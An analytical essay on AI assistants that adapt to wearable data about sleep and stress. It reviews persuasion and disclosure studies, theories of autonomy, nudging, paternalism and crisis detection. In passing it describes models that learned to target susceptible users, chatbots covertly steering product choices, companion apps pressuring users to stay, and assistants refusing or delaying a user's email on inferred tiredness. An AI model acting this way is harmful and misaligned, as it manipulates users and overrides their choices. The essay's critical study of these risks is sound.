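Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, but appeals that keep people talking when they have decided to leave and don't enjoy staying are a fairly clear case of manipulation. In just-in-time intervention terms, the goodbye is the decision point, and the number of further messages is the proximal outcome. A smoking program uses the same method, but for the user's goal instead of the company's. A model that learns from engagement could also learn to make such appeals without being told to, much as the models trained on simulated users' approval learned to target susceptible users.

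### Does telling people protect them?

Companies could respond to these risks by telling users what the assistant does, but the evidence suggests that disclosure helps people notice influence more than resist it.

In the virtual reality debates, the chatbot's ratings dropped once people knew about the sensing, and the advantage from sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. People's opinions still moved toward the chatbot's position about as much as before. The warning seems to have changed what people thought of the chatbot without protecting them from its influence. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or boredom with debating could explain the drop in ratings. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate change in how far opinions moved.

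*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a much larger test, though of advertising rather than sensing. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked for promotion. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose the promoted books, 61.2% did so. When the researchers warned people in advance and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still did. The 5.7-point fall was not statistically significant, with a rough interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The warning and label may therefore have helped a little, but most of the persuasive effect remained.

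A chatbot that made no effort to persuade placed the promoted books first but described them neutrally, and only 26.8% of people chose one. Removing the instruction to persuade therefore reduced the share choosing a promoted book about six times as much as adding a label and a warning did.

When the researchers instructed the chatbot to hide its intent, it became less persuasive (40.7%) but much harder to catch. On a measure that combined noticing the bias with naming the right books, people scored 9.5%, compared with 17.9% for open persuasion and 35.1% with the label. A company that cares about its reputation may prefer hidden persuasion for this reason, even though it is less effective.

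Warnings had limited effects in politics too. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) used a pop-up to warn people when a political ad was aimed at their personality (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). In three studies, the targeted ads kept a persuasive advantage despite the warning.

A warning about manipulation may work better if it arrives with the manipulative message. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that monitors a conversation and alerts the user to tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. In a test of the tool, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them. Without the tool, people followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. Warnings at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. Neither briefing people beforehand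 nor showing warnings that required a written response reduced it significantly.

The successful warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Across the study, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Perhaps the alert made them pause over a recommendation without thinking about why. Each group had only about 30 people, so the result needs repeating. Even with the best warning, people followed the steered advice more than half the time.

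### A visible sign, an off switch and a log

Wei and colleagues propose three safeguards for assistants that use body data: a persistent indicator of when the data are in use, a mode that genuinely does not use them, and a log. They tested none of these, but the experiments above give some idea of what each would need to do.

The sign should describe the data, such as "this reply used last night's sleep", rather than state a guess about the user's feelings. That avoids telling someone that she is stressed, which could be wrong and might make her feel worse, as false feedback about sleep did in people with insomnia. It should also appear next to the reply it concerns, since the browser tool's warnings worked better than a briefing. But a sign that data are in use doesn't show what they changed. One participant in the debates knew about the sensing and still "couldn't really tell what it was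 doing with it." For the angry email, the assistant could show the softened draft beside the one it would have written without the data, so that the user could see which sentence it had removed.

The off switch has to remove the instructions from the prompt as well as the sensor feed. In the pilot for the debates, judges saw emotional adaptation in 15% of cases when the model had only the instructions, compared with 7% when it had neither instructions nor data. If the instructions stay, the assistant may continue to infer feelings from whatever it has left, including the user's own words, which were enough to produce the extra errors with sad users. The switch also has to block any notes about sleep or stress in the assistant's memory. The rest of the service has to stay the same, because few people will turn off sensing if that also turns off the calendar.

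An outside tester could check whether the switch for turning off sensing works without seeing the company's code. The tester would turn sensing off, load the account with records of good sleep, then of bad sleep, and send the same requests each time. If the switch works, the replies should differ no more than they ordinarily would.

The log would record which signals the model received, when it received them, and its instructions for using them. The instructions may be the most revealing part. An instruction to adapt to the signals without mentioning them would be direct evidence of hidden adaptation, and no user could discover that instruction from the conversation. The log would also contain intimate health data, so the user should be able to read and delete her own copy.

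Logs are much less useful without something to compare them with. Wei and colleagues noticed the missing question marks only because half of their debates had no sensing. If every debate had used the data, the transcripts would have looked like ordinary arguments with a rather assertive chatbot. A company could get a comparison by running a trial like the one outlined earlier, in which the model receives the data in only half of conversations.

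## Does acting on inferred states support or undermine autonomy?

Autonomy is, roughly, a person's capacity to run her own life. Even an honest assistant that doesn't try to prolong conversations can undermine autonomy by influencing decisions that people would rather make alone. It can also support autonomy, since people often fail to do what they have decided to do, and a reminder may help.

Suppose the woman with the watch is still working on a report at 8:30 p.m. Her heart rate variability (HRV) is well below its usual level, so the assistant sends her the message "Time to stop for tonight?" The message doesn't mention the watch. Such messages are on by default and she never asked for them, but she can swipe this one away. People who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether the message respects her autonomy, partly because they mean different things by "autonomy".

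### Three accounts of autonomy

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt focused on how a person's desires fit together. He gives the example of an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't endorse. Someone who keeps answering emails at night while wishing she would stop has a milder version of this problem. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them.

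Frankfurt and Dworkin disagree about whether the origin of a desire matters. For Frankfurt, it doesn't, as long as the person identifies with the desire now. Dworkin also requires that manipulation not have distorted the person's reflection on it. Suppose two years of evening messages have made the woman wholeheartedly want to stop at nine. On Frankfurt's account she is autonomous when she stops, but on Dworkin's we would first need to know how the messages changed her mind. A common objection to both accounts is that people can also get their higher-order desires from others. She may want to be someone who stops at nine only because every wellness app she has owned recommended it.

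Relational accounts of autonomy, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in a 2000 collection, hold that other people shape what a person values and how well she can reflect on it. On some versions, she also needs real opportunities to act on her decisions to be autonomous. If her manager expects replies at ten at night, she may sincerely decide to stop working in the evenings and still be unable to. The more demanding versions risk justifying a lot of interference. If she is proud of working until midnight, someone could argue that an exploitative workplace taught her that pride. This may be true, but an assistant that reasoned this way could overrule almost anything she said she wanted.

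The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a psychological need to feel that one acts willingly. Following advice one agrees with can satisfy this need, but acting out of guilt doesn't, even when nobody else applies pressure. In 2018, Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Ryan turned the theory into a design model that considers psychological needs separately at several levels, including the decision to adopt a product, its interface, the behaviour it promotes and the user's life as a whole. A sleep app might give people plenty of choice in its settings and still leave them feeling that they have to obey a score every morning.

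This third account is the easiest to test, because researchers can ask people how they feel. But a person who doesn't notice an influence may feel free, so good ratings can't rule out manipulation.

### Helping people do what they already want

The case for prompts is clearest when someone's behaviour no longer matches their intentions. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026), a study of problematic smartphone use, recommends triggering interventions when such a mismatch is predicted. Someone who planned to watch videos for an hour and is doing so doesn't need help. Interrupting them may provoke reactance, the urge to resist pressure by doing the opposite.

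By that standard, low HRV is a poor trigger for the evening message. The assistant would also need to know whether the woman meant to be working now, and a calendar entry for dinner at 7:30 would be better evidence of that than her HRV.

*To Stop or Not to Stop* also recommends making interventions stronger as the gap widens and letting users adjust the decision rule. Stronger interventions could easily work against autonomy, because the predicted gap may be widest, and the pressure therefore greatest, on the evenings when she has simply changed her mind and most wants to carry on.

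Supporters of self-tracking claim more broadly that it empowers people. They argue that the device gives people information about their bodies that they couldn't get otherwise, that this information leads to better decisions, and that prompts help people carry out those decisions. In their overview of the ethics of mobile health, Schmietow and Marckmann describe a continuum of supposed gains, from patient autonomy to user autonomy to better health literacy. The humorist David Sedaris described in 2014 how, after a day of 12,000 steps, he would go out again for another 3,000 because he felt that his fitness band expected more of him. The band supported his autonomy in Frankfurt's sense if he wanted to walk more, but by the standards of self-determination theory it supported his autonomy less if he walked mainly to avoid feeling that he had let it down.

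Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised nudging, proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This rules out imposing the designer's idea of a good life, but it leaves open which of a person's judgements counts. In January the woman may want to stop by nine, at half past eight tonight she may want to keep going until she finishes, and tomorrow she may be glad or sorry that she stopped. Her judgement may also come to depend on the messages, if after a year of them she rates her evenings by HRV. The economist Robert Sugden also objects that people who admit to breaking their resolutions haven't thereby asked anyone to steer them.

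An assistant could try to infer a user's goals as well as her state. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) describes a system that infers objectives from what the user is currently doing. Participants were highly satisfied with how accurate and useful the objectives were, but the paper warns that people may accept them too readily instead of thinking about their own. Satisfaction with an inferred goal is therefore weak evidence that the user already had it. The paper suggests pausing the system from time to time so that users can enter objectives themselves.

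The trials provide only modest evidence that acting on inferred states supports autonomy. Messages helped medical interns slightly after bad weeks, and walking suggestions added about 35 steps. Prompts that change behaviour so little can't do much for a person's autonomy, however well they fit her goals.

### Nudges that learn

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a change to how people encounter a choice that predictably alters what they choose, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. The evening message is a nudge. Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, argues that data make nudges far more powerful. A speed hump is an ordinary nudge, and it slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out a new one from her location and the traffic. Yeung calls nudges that software continuously personalises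 and updates "hypernudges". The later HeartSteps algorithm fits this description because it adjusted its suggestions to each person's response.

Yeung discusses three objections to nudges. The first is that a company may use them for illegitimate purposes. She mentions an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether other users' emotions would affect what those people posted. The second is that many nudges exploit weaknesses in people's thinking and so bypass their reasoning, which is disrespectful even when the purpose is good. The third is that people can't inspect the algorithm.

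Companies usually reply that users have consented. Yeung doubts that this consent means much, partly because hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and she cites an estimate that reading them would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived. A cafeteria could put up a sign saying that it places healthy food more prominently to encourage people to choose it. The sign might remove the deception, but Yeung expects it would also weaken the nudge.

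Part of the best reply comes from her own example. Most drivers are glad that Google Maps updates its advice, because they chose the destination. Continuous personalisation seems fairly harmless when users have picked the goal and can tell whether they have reached it. The woman at her desk didn't pick a goal, and she can't easily tell whether stopping early helped her.

Yeung's description of hypernudges as "extraordinarily powerful" also fits badly with the small effects in the health trials. But a small effect on each person can still give a company a lot of influence. If an evening message stops one in a hundred people who would otherwise have continued, a company that sends it to ten million such people changes what 100,000 of them do that evening.

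The experiments on hidden persuasion suggest that a disclosure like the cafeteria sign weakens an influence less than Yeung expects. An honest explanation would therefore probably leave the evening message about as effective as before, so the woman shouldn't count on the explanation to protect her.

Thaler set three conditions for a good nudge. It should be transparent and never misleading, people should be able to opt out easily (ideally with one click), and there should be good reason to believe that it makes them better off. The evening message arguably fails the first condition, because it doesn't show what triggered it. It meets the second if one swipe or setting stops all such messages, not just tonight's. The evidence that it meets the third is poor, because exercises triggered by low HRV lowered people's stress ratings no more than randomly timed ones did.

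### What makes a prompt manipulative?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion, by contrast, gives people reasons they can evaluate, and coercion openly removes their acceptable alternatives. Deception is one form of manipulation, but someone can also manipulate people by playing on their desires or fears without saying anything false.

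On this definition, a nudge such as a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is in plain view and helps people think. Putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a bias and is meant to escape notice. Susser and colleagues describe a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people with suspected depression only at the times of day when they probably feel worst. They would condemn this targeting, even though some of those people might benefit from seeing a psychiatrist.

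The advertisement has almost the same structure as a just-in-time adaptive intervention. The same detector of vulnerable moments can serve health researchers, who look for them because people may need help then, and a manipulator, who looks for them because people are easier to influence. On this definition, the two uses differ in whether the influence is hidden and whether it exploits the vulnerability or helps the person overcome it.

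Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation does harm even when it is for someone's own good. If software secretly gets a man to eat better and work harder, he is healthier, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does. They compare this to waking up without a bad habit after fighting it for a lifetime, which would be welcome but confusing. They accept that a large enough benefit could justify the harm, for example if manipulation were the only way to save someone's life.

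*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so claims that a technology reduces autonomy need empirical evidence. This is convincing if autonomy is a lasting capacity, because one manipulated evening hardly damages it. On Frankfurt's account, the woman may even endorse the desire that the manipulation produced. The argument is less convincing if autonomy is a property of each decision and depends on how she reached it, which is closer to Susser and colleagues' view. Empirical tests won't settle which definition is better, but they could show whether people lose confidence in their own judgement after months of hidden prompts.

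The definition has two awkward consequences for AI assistants. The first concerns open pressure. When a companion app responds to a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", the appeal isn't hidden. Susser and colleagues would probably call it attempted manipulation that fails if the user sees through it. They could add that the user doesn't know the purpose of the appeal, which may be to increase the time people spend on the app.

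If an assistant that learns from approval starts exploiting its user's lack of sleep without anyone telling it to, it isn't obvious that anybody intended to manipulate her. It still seems reasonable to hold the company responsible once it knows about the pattern or has decided not to look for it.

### Whose business is it?

Lanzing, a philosopher who writes about privacy, argues that self-tracking can strengthen people's autonomy but often cancels the gain by exposing too much about them to an audience they can't identify. This argument concerns informational privacy, which is control over who knows what about us. Decisional privacy is protection from unwanted interference in our decisions. What it protects against depends on the relationship, so a partner may comment on how someone raises their children, but a boss may not.

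The argument from decisional privacy starts from the idea that people need some freedom from uninvited comment to live in their own way. They don't expect companies to comment on their health, working hours or drinking, and an assistant that does so interferes even if they ignore its advice. This is the only objection here that implies the evening message could wrong the woman without changing what she does.

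People may buy fitness bands because they want comments, but someone who asked for coaching on her running may not have invited advice about when to stop working. Products also change after people accept them, as when OpenAI changed the default permission for new health connections in September. Telling people to leave the device at home is less helpful if their employer or insurer encourages them to wear it.

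Commercial aims add another problem. Suppose the evening message links to a discounted course on "recovery", in the same typeface as the health advice. The woman may trust the offer as health advice when she should be judging it as a customer. If it arrives at half past eight because she usually feels guilty about working then, the guilt may make her want a course she otherwise wouldn't. The company can fairly reply that the course might help her and that doctors also earn money from their advice, but these points support a labelled offer at a neutral time just as well as an unlabelled one sent when she feels guilty.

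Many people already suspect such motives. In a survey of 1,029 Dutch mobile users published in 2018, 29% agreed that app developers' main interest is improving users' health, and 43% disagreed. Health app users were more trusting; 38% agreed, compared with 27% of non-users. Using an app may build trust, or trusting people may be more willing to install one.

### Information without the means to act on it

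A wearable can show someone that she needs more rest, but it can't give her a shorter shift, childcare or a quiet bedroom. On a relational view of autonomy, this limits the claim that self-tracking empowers people. Those with money and flexible jobs can act on the advice, while others may get only worry and a sense of failure. One theme in *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support*, an interview study of people with type 2 diabetes, was how limited such support is without other kinds of coaching.

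This argument counts against exaggerated claims more than against wearables. A person with little control over her working hours may still use a record of short nights to ask for a different rota. In *The Limits of Empowerment*, Morley and Floridi (2019) propose that health services stop describing these tools as empowering and call them "digital companions" instead. In a shorter statement of the idea, they argue that the tools can enhance autonomy by helping patients have a more balanced conversation with their clinician, if the patients have the skills to use the information. They accept that a new description won't prevent harm. "Companion" is also an unfortunate word because it recalls companion apps that pressure people to stay when they try to leave.

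In *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, Kühler argues that AI health apps seem to become potentially paternalistic as they analyse data and work out advice more independently. Paternalism usually means interfering with someone's choices for her own good, without her consent. Here, nobody at the company decided that this woman should stop working tonight. One possible reply is that the paternalism is still ultimately people's, because they chose the goal, the data and the range of permitted messages. That reply works well for an app with 48 approved suggestions, but less well for a language model that can write anything.

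### Do people feel supported or controlled?

There is little direct evidence on this question. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, a systematic review of just-in-time adaptive interventions for adolescents and young adults, found "insufficient ethical transparency" in the research, including too little involvement of young people in the design. Many trials measure whether people answer prompts, but this is weak evidence of whether they feel in control, since someone may answer out of gratitude or to stop the phone buzzing. The workers in the study by Howe and colleagues seem to have felt some of both, since they felt accountable but wanted a say in the timing.

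Professionals tend to favour explaining nudges to users. *The role of behavioral nudges in sustaining public health engagement* reports interviews with experts about Tawakkalna, a Saudi government app. Several warned of "implicit consent drift", in which users forget what they agreed to, so the app's personalisation becomes hidden from them. Almost half believed that telling people why they received a nudge would make it seem less manipulative. This is plausible, but the experts were predicting users' reactions, and an explanation could change how a nudge seems without making it any less manipulative.

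*Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges*, a review of the wider literature, found a general preference for nudges that make people reflect, rather than nudges that work automatically, especially in clinical settings. For the evening message, asking her whether she wants to stop would be a reflective nudge, and quietly dimming her laptop screen would be an automatic one.

A micro-randomized trial could test some of this quite cheaply. Volunteers would receive evening messages that randomly included or omitted the reason for their timing, and would sometimes rate how pressured they felt. The researchers should also ask the next morning whether participants were glad they had stopped or carried on. Without that question, the researchers might choose the most pleasant wording.

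### One evening message, several verdicts

The table returns to the message as first described, which is on by default, doesn't mention HRV and is easy to swipe away.

| Account | Verdict on the message | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed desires | Supportive if she wants to stop but keeps failing to | A goal she would reject on reflection |
| Relational autonomy | Unclear until we know whether she can afford to stop | Her job and her manager, more than any feature of the message |
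| Self-determination theory | Fine if it feels like an offer | Repeated prompts, or wording that makes her feel guilty |
| Better off as judged by herself | Unproven | Evidence that she is usually glad the next day |
| Hidden influence | Borderline, since she sees the message but not why it came now | An explanation that is easy to find |
| Hypernudging | Suspect, even with an explanation | Outside checks on the company and its aims |
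| Decisional privacy | Doubtful, because she didn't invite comment on her work | Her own request for it |
| Paternalism | Mildly paternalistic | Her own choice of the goal |

Who chose the goal affects more of these verdicts than anything else. If in January she had asked the assistant to tell her to stop on evenings when her HRV was low, the message would no longer be paternalistic or an intrusion. It would also be more likely to match a desire she endorses. Yeung might still object to the company's power, and the relational worry would be untouched. (How far a January request should bind her tonight becomes a harder question once the assistant does more than send messages.)

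Showing the user what triggered the message would answer the charge of hidden influence, but it might not give her a good reason to stop working. "Your heart rate variability is 20% below your average" sounds like evidence, but she probably can't tell what it implies, and a glass of wine could have caused it. She can judge for herself whether "You have been working for eleven hours" is a good reason to stop. The assistant can honestly give that reason only if the hours triggered the message, so a designer who wants to persuade people openly may have to choose a different tailoring variable.

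Refusing is easy if one swipe stops the message, but harder if the message returns every ten minutes or if each refusal lowers a "recovery score" that she sees in the morning. Her refusals are also evidence of what she wants. If she dismisses the message twelve evenings in a row, the assistant should ask whether she still wants it, instead of looking for a moment when she is too tired to refuse.

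Who profits from the message matters because she can't check the choices behind it, such as the HRV cutoff or the hour it arrives. A company that sells recovery courses has a reason to set the cutoff so that she often seems to need one. An employer that pays for the assistant might have the opposite interest, and could switch the messages off in the last week of the quarter. She would then work late with no message to object to, and without a record of when the feature was on, she couldn't know that anyone had switched it off.

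## Should an assistant hold back because a user seems tired or distressed?

The evening message left the woman free to keep working, but an assistant that sends her email could also refuse to send it. With current detectors, a short night's sleep or a high stress score can justify at most asking her a question. A refusal is much easier to defend if she asked for it in advance or if there are strong signs that her life is in danger.

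### Four ways to respond

When a user asks an assistant to send an angry email at nine in the evening, the assistant could ask whether she wants to send it tonight. It could give her more information, such as the calendar entry showing that her colleague's deadline is Thursday. It could also hold the email until eight the next morning or decline to send it.

If a user who seems tired asks an assistant to send an email, asking her a question first takes a few seconds of her time. Giving her information takes about as long, though a remark about how badly she slept may also make her feel worse. Delaying the email takes away her choice of when to act, and sometimes that is the only choice that matters. If the email is a bid due at midnight, holding it until morning amounts to refusing to send it. Declining to send it limits her most, but how much depends on her alternatives. She can probably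 send the email herself, while someone who can't type and relies on voice control may have no other way to do it.

The ease of overriding matters too. A ten-second delay with a "send now" button is closer to a question than to a refusal.

### Soft and hard paternalism

A soft paternalist interferes with a choice only to check whether it is really the person's own, meaning she knows the relevant facts and can think about them. A hard paternalist overrides the choice even if it passes that check. John Stuart Mill thought a bystander could justifiably grab a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man presumably doesn't want to fall in the river. If the man turns out to know the risk and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him, but a hard paternalist would still stop him.

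Asking and informing the user are at most soft paternalism, and so is delaying the email only long enough to check that she wants to send it. Once she has confirmed that she does, holding it until morning is hard paternalism, unless she is too tired for her confirmation to count. That exception is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to overrule her can claim that she is too tired to decide.

### What tiredness and stress do to judgement

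Sleep loss seems to make decisions worse on average. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a 2025 review, found reduced decision-making ability in 16 of 25 articles. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites another review, in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep deprivation to riskier decisions. These counts indicate the direction of the effect but don't measure its size.

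Many of the experiments also involve far more sleep loss than a watch normally records, and far more than a night with five hours in bed. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours. The students took more risks in a dice game and made poorer use of negative feedback, although they used positive feedback as well as before.

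The 2025 review describes an experiment in which people took more risks after several nights of partial sleep loss, but not significantly more after one night without any sleep. If this result holds up, an assistant has another reason to pay more attention to a run of short nights than to how long the user slept last night. However, *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026) notes that sleep loss doesn't affect all kinds of thinking equally.

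The evidence on stress is weaker. In *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) pooled experiments on whether stress makes people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, and found no effect. But in *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that stressed men chose options with long-term rewards less often in a task with uncertain outcomes. The tasks differ, so both results could be right, but they give little reason to distrust someone's judgement because they are stressed.

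An average impairment is also weak evidence about any one person. Suppose a bad night's sleep lowers scores on a test of judgement by half a standard deviation, which would be a substantial effect. If scores follow a normal distribution, 31% of tired people would still score higher than the average rested person. Doctors assess whether a patient can make a particular decision by asking whether she can understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice. A patient can pass this test while somewhat below her best, as most parents of newborn babies would during months of poor sleep.

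### How sure does the assistant need to be?

Suppose that acting brings a benefit B if the estimate is right and a cost C if it is wrong, and that doing nothing counts as zero. If p is the probability that the estimate is right, acting is worthwhile on average when

pB − (1 − p)C > 0

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

The table applies this to the email. The values of B and C are invented, on a scale where 1 is the benefit of a well-placed question. The last column assumes that 31% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier base-rate example.

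| Response | B | C | Probability needed | Average result at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 | 0.2 | 17% | +0.17 |
| Add information | 1 | 0.4 | 29% | +0.03 |
| Delay until morning | 2 | 3 | 60% | −1.5 |
| Decline | 2 | 6 | 75% | −3.5 |

So the same alarm would be enough reason to ask a question, but not nearly enough to refuse. Even the 66% based on cStress's laboratory figures would be too low for a refusal.

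Using 31% overestimates the expected benefit of acting, because it is only the probability that she is stressed. She also has to be better off if the assistant acts. The two researchers who tested a stress-triggered chatbot on themselves wanted its help with fewer than half of their unpleasant events. If half of the truly stressed users would benefit from a question, the probability of a benefit falls to about 15%, and even asking isn't quite worthwhile.

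A response can also pass the threshold and still be worse than another available response. At 80%, declining is worth 0.4 on average, while asking is worth 0.76. Declining is better than asking only above about 85%.

The formula treats each evening separately, but a question whose burden is 0.2 the first time may be far more burdensome the twentieth. A user who learns to dismiss the question without reading it also loses its benefit on the one evening when it matters.

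The formula also leaves out rights. It counts a user's objection only as part of C, so if a company sets B high enough, an assistant following the formula will overrule almost anyone. Most people think a competent adult may send a rude email even if she would be better off not sending it. One way to respect this is to use the formula only to choose among asking, informing and staying silent, and to require some other justification, such as the user's earlier consent, for anything stronger.

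Rare catastrophes cause the opposite problem. When B is enormous, the threshold drops so low that a system should act on alarms that are nearly always false, and the result depends on probabilities too small to estimate well.

### Rules people write for themselves

A person can avoid much of this by deciding in advance. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told the crew to ignore him if he begged to be released. Psychiatry borrowed the idea for Ulysses contracts, or self-binding directives. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that people use them to consent in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis. Unlike ordinary advance directives, they can't be revoked in the circumstances they were written for.

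The case for self-binding directives is strongest when someone knows from experience what is coming. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that a person who knows mania will almost certainly do her enormous damage may rationally prefer to let people she trusts enforce treatment. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, but according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, very few people have completed one, and compulsory care seldom relies on one.

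Consumer devices offer much gentler versions, which prompt people without restraining them. *WatchGuardian* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a smartwatch system that lets users choose a habit they want to stop, such as nail-biting or leg-shaking. The user performs the action a few times for ten seconds each, and software trains a detector on the watch's movement data. The watch then vibrates when it detects the habit. In tests with 26 people, accuracy was 77% with one example and 88% with ten.

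Twenty-one people then watched videos in two sessions on different days. In one session the watch vibrated when it detected the habit they had chosen, and in the other it vibrated every ten minutes regardless. Time spent on the habit fell by 64% with detection and 35% with the fixed schedule. The watch sent slightly more reminders with detection (11.8 per session against 9.0), but the extra reminders didn't seem to explain the larger drop.

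Most stress trials lack this comparison, and here the timing clearly helped, especially during engaging videos, when people were presumably less aware of their hands. The task was much easier than detecting stress, since nail-biting is a visible movement and the user had already said that she wanted to stop. But each session lasted only a little over two hours. The habits became even rarer in the ten minutes after the reminders ended, which Lei and colleagues take as a promising sign of a lasting effect. It could also mean that people were settling down or remembering the camera on the ceiling, which would explain part of the fall in both sessions but not the difference between them.

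*Time2Stop* (2024) tested prompts meant to reduce excessive phone use. Participants spent two weeks labelling when they were overusing apps, and a model learned from the labels. They then received prompts for four weeks. Each of the 71 people in the analysis rotated daily between random prompts, prompts from a fixed personal model, and prompts from a model that retrained every night on their feedback, with or without an explanation of why the prompt had appeared.

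People agreed with the retrained model's prompts more often than with random ones, and they were about 40% more likely to close the app if the prompt also came with an explanation. But the retrained model reduced visits to the apps only slightly more than random prompts did. Compared with a week without prompts, visits fell by 7% on days with random prompts and by 8% to 10% on days with the retrained model (slightly less in the paper's own summary). Time in the apps fell by similar amounts, but these falls were not significant. People seem to have closed an app when the prompt explained why they should, then reopened it later.

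### What if the later self objects?

Neither system has to settle a real dispute, because the user can ignore a vibration or a pop-up. Some users still resisted WatchGuardian. One said "I wanted to compete with it", and another tested which movements it would miss. Early false alarms also made some people distrust it. In Time2Stop, the later self can also change the rule, because the model learns from her feedback. Someone absorbed in an app can mark a correct prompt as wrong, and by the next day the rule is slightly more lenient. The paper acknowledges that compulsive users might mislabel prompts like this.

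A binding rule has to say whether a person's earlier or later wishes take priority. Mania gives a reason to favor the earlier ones, since during an episode a person may hold beliefs and take risks that she rejects both before and after it. Even then, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies the main concern as how to be sure that her capacity is impaired when others enforce the directive. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects that these contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. In that case, enforcing the contract seems closer to forbidding her to change her mind than to rescuing her from an illness.

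An assistant is in a far worse position to judge than a psychiatrist who has met the patient. It also can't treat the user's objection as evidence of impairment, because then no objection could ever succeed. The user may have learned something since January, such as that her colleague is about to send the client the wrong figures.

A sensible rule for the email would therefore let her override it. In January she could tell the assistant to hold any email to a colleague written after 9 p.m. until 8 a.m. the next day, unless she asks again after a ten-minute wait. She could also have it show her the reason she gave when she set the rule. The wait gives her earlier decision some weight without making it final, and she should be able to choose its length. The rule could expire after three months unless she renews it. Because it relies on the time of day instead of a stress score, the assistant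 doesn't need to infer her state.

### Suicidal crisis

A suicidal crisis is the hardest case for the view that an assistant should only ask questions. The harm is irreversible, many people are later glad they survived, and someone in that state may reject help she would otherwise want. The evidence also usually comes from what she writes, which can be far more explicit than a heart rate.

OpenAI trains its models to respond to distress and also uses separate systems to detect it. It worked with clinicians to write guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, and used them to train and test its models. It also began sending some conversations to another model. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that signs of acute distress would switch a conversation to a reasoning model, which the company said followed safety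 guidelines more consistently. The models direct people to helplines and refuse to give instructions for self-harm. Only the refusal counts as declining in the sense used above, and it covers one narrow kind of request.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder put weekly users at roughly 800 million, which makes about 1.2 million people a week. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a reasonable psychiatrist might disagree with some of the scores, whether the reply was counted as a failure or a success.

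OpenAI also says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. At this prevalence, a hypothetical detector that caught 95% of these users and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would still be wrong about seven of every eight people it flagged. A flagged person would therefore have about a 12% chance of being in real danger. If helping someone in danger does 100 units of good and showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does 1 unit of harm, showing the number is justified above about a 1% chance, so the detector is good enough for that. If mistakenly alerting a friend does 20 units of harm, an alert is justified only above about 17%, so someone would have to check the conversation first.

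OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, introduced that May, that lets an adult name one person whom the company may alert. If OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour, and any alert gives the general reason without including the chat. The user gives this instruction in advance, but it is not a Ulysses contract because the user can remove the contact at any time, presumably even during a crisis.

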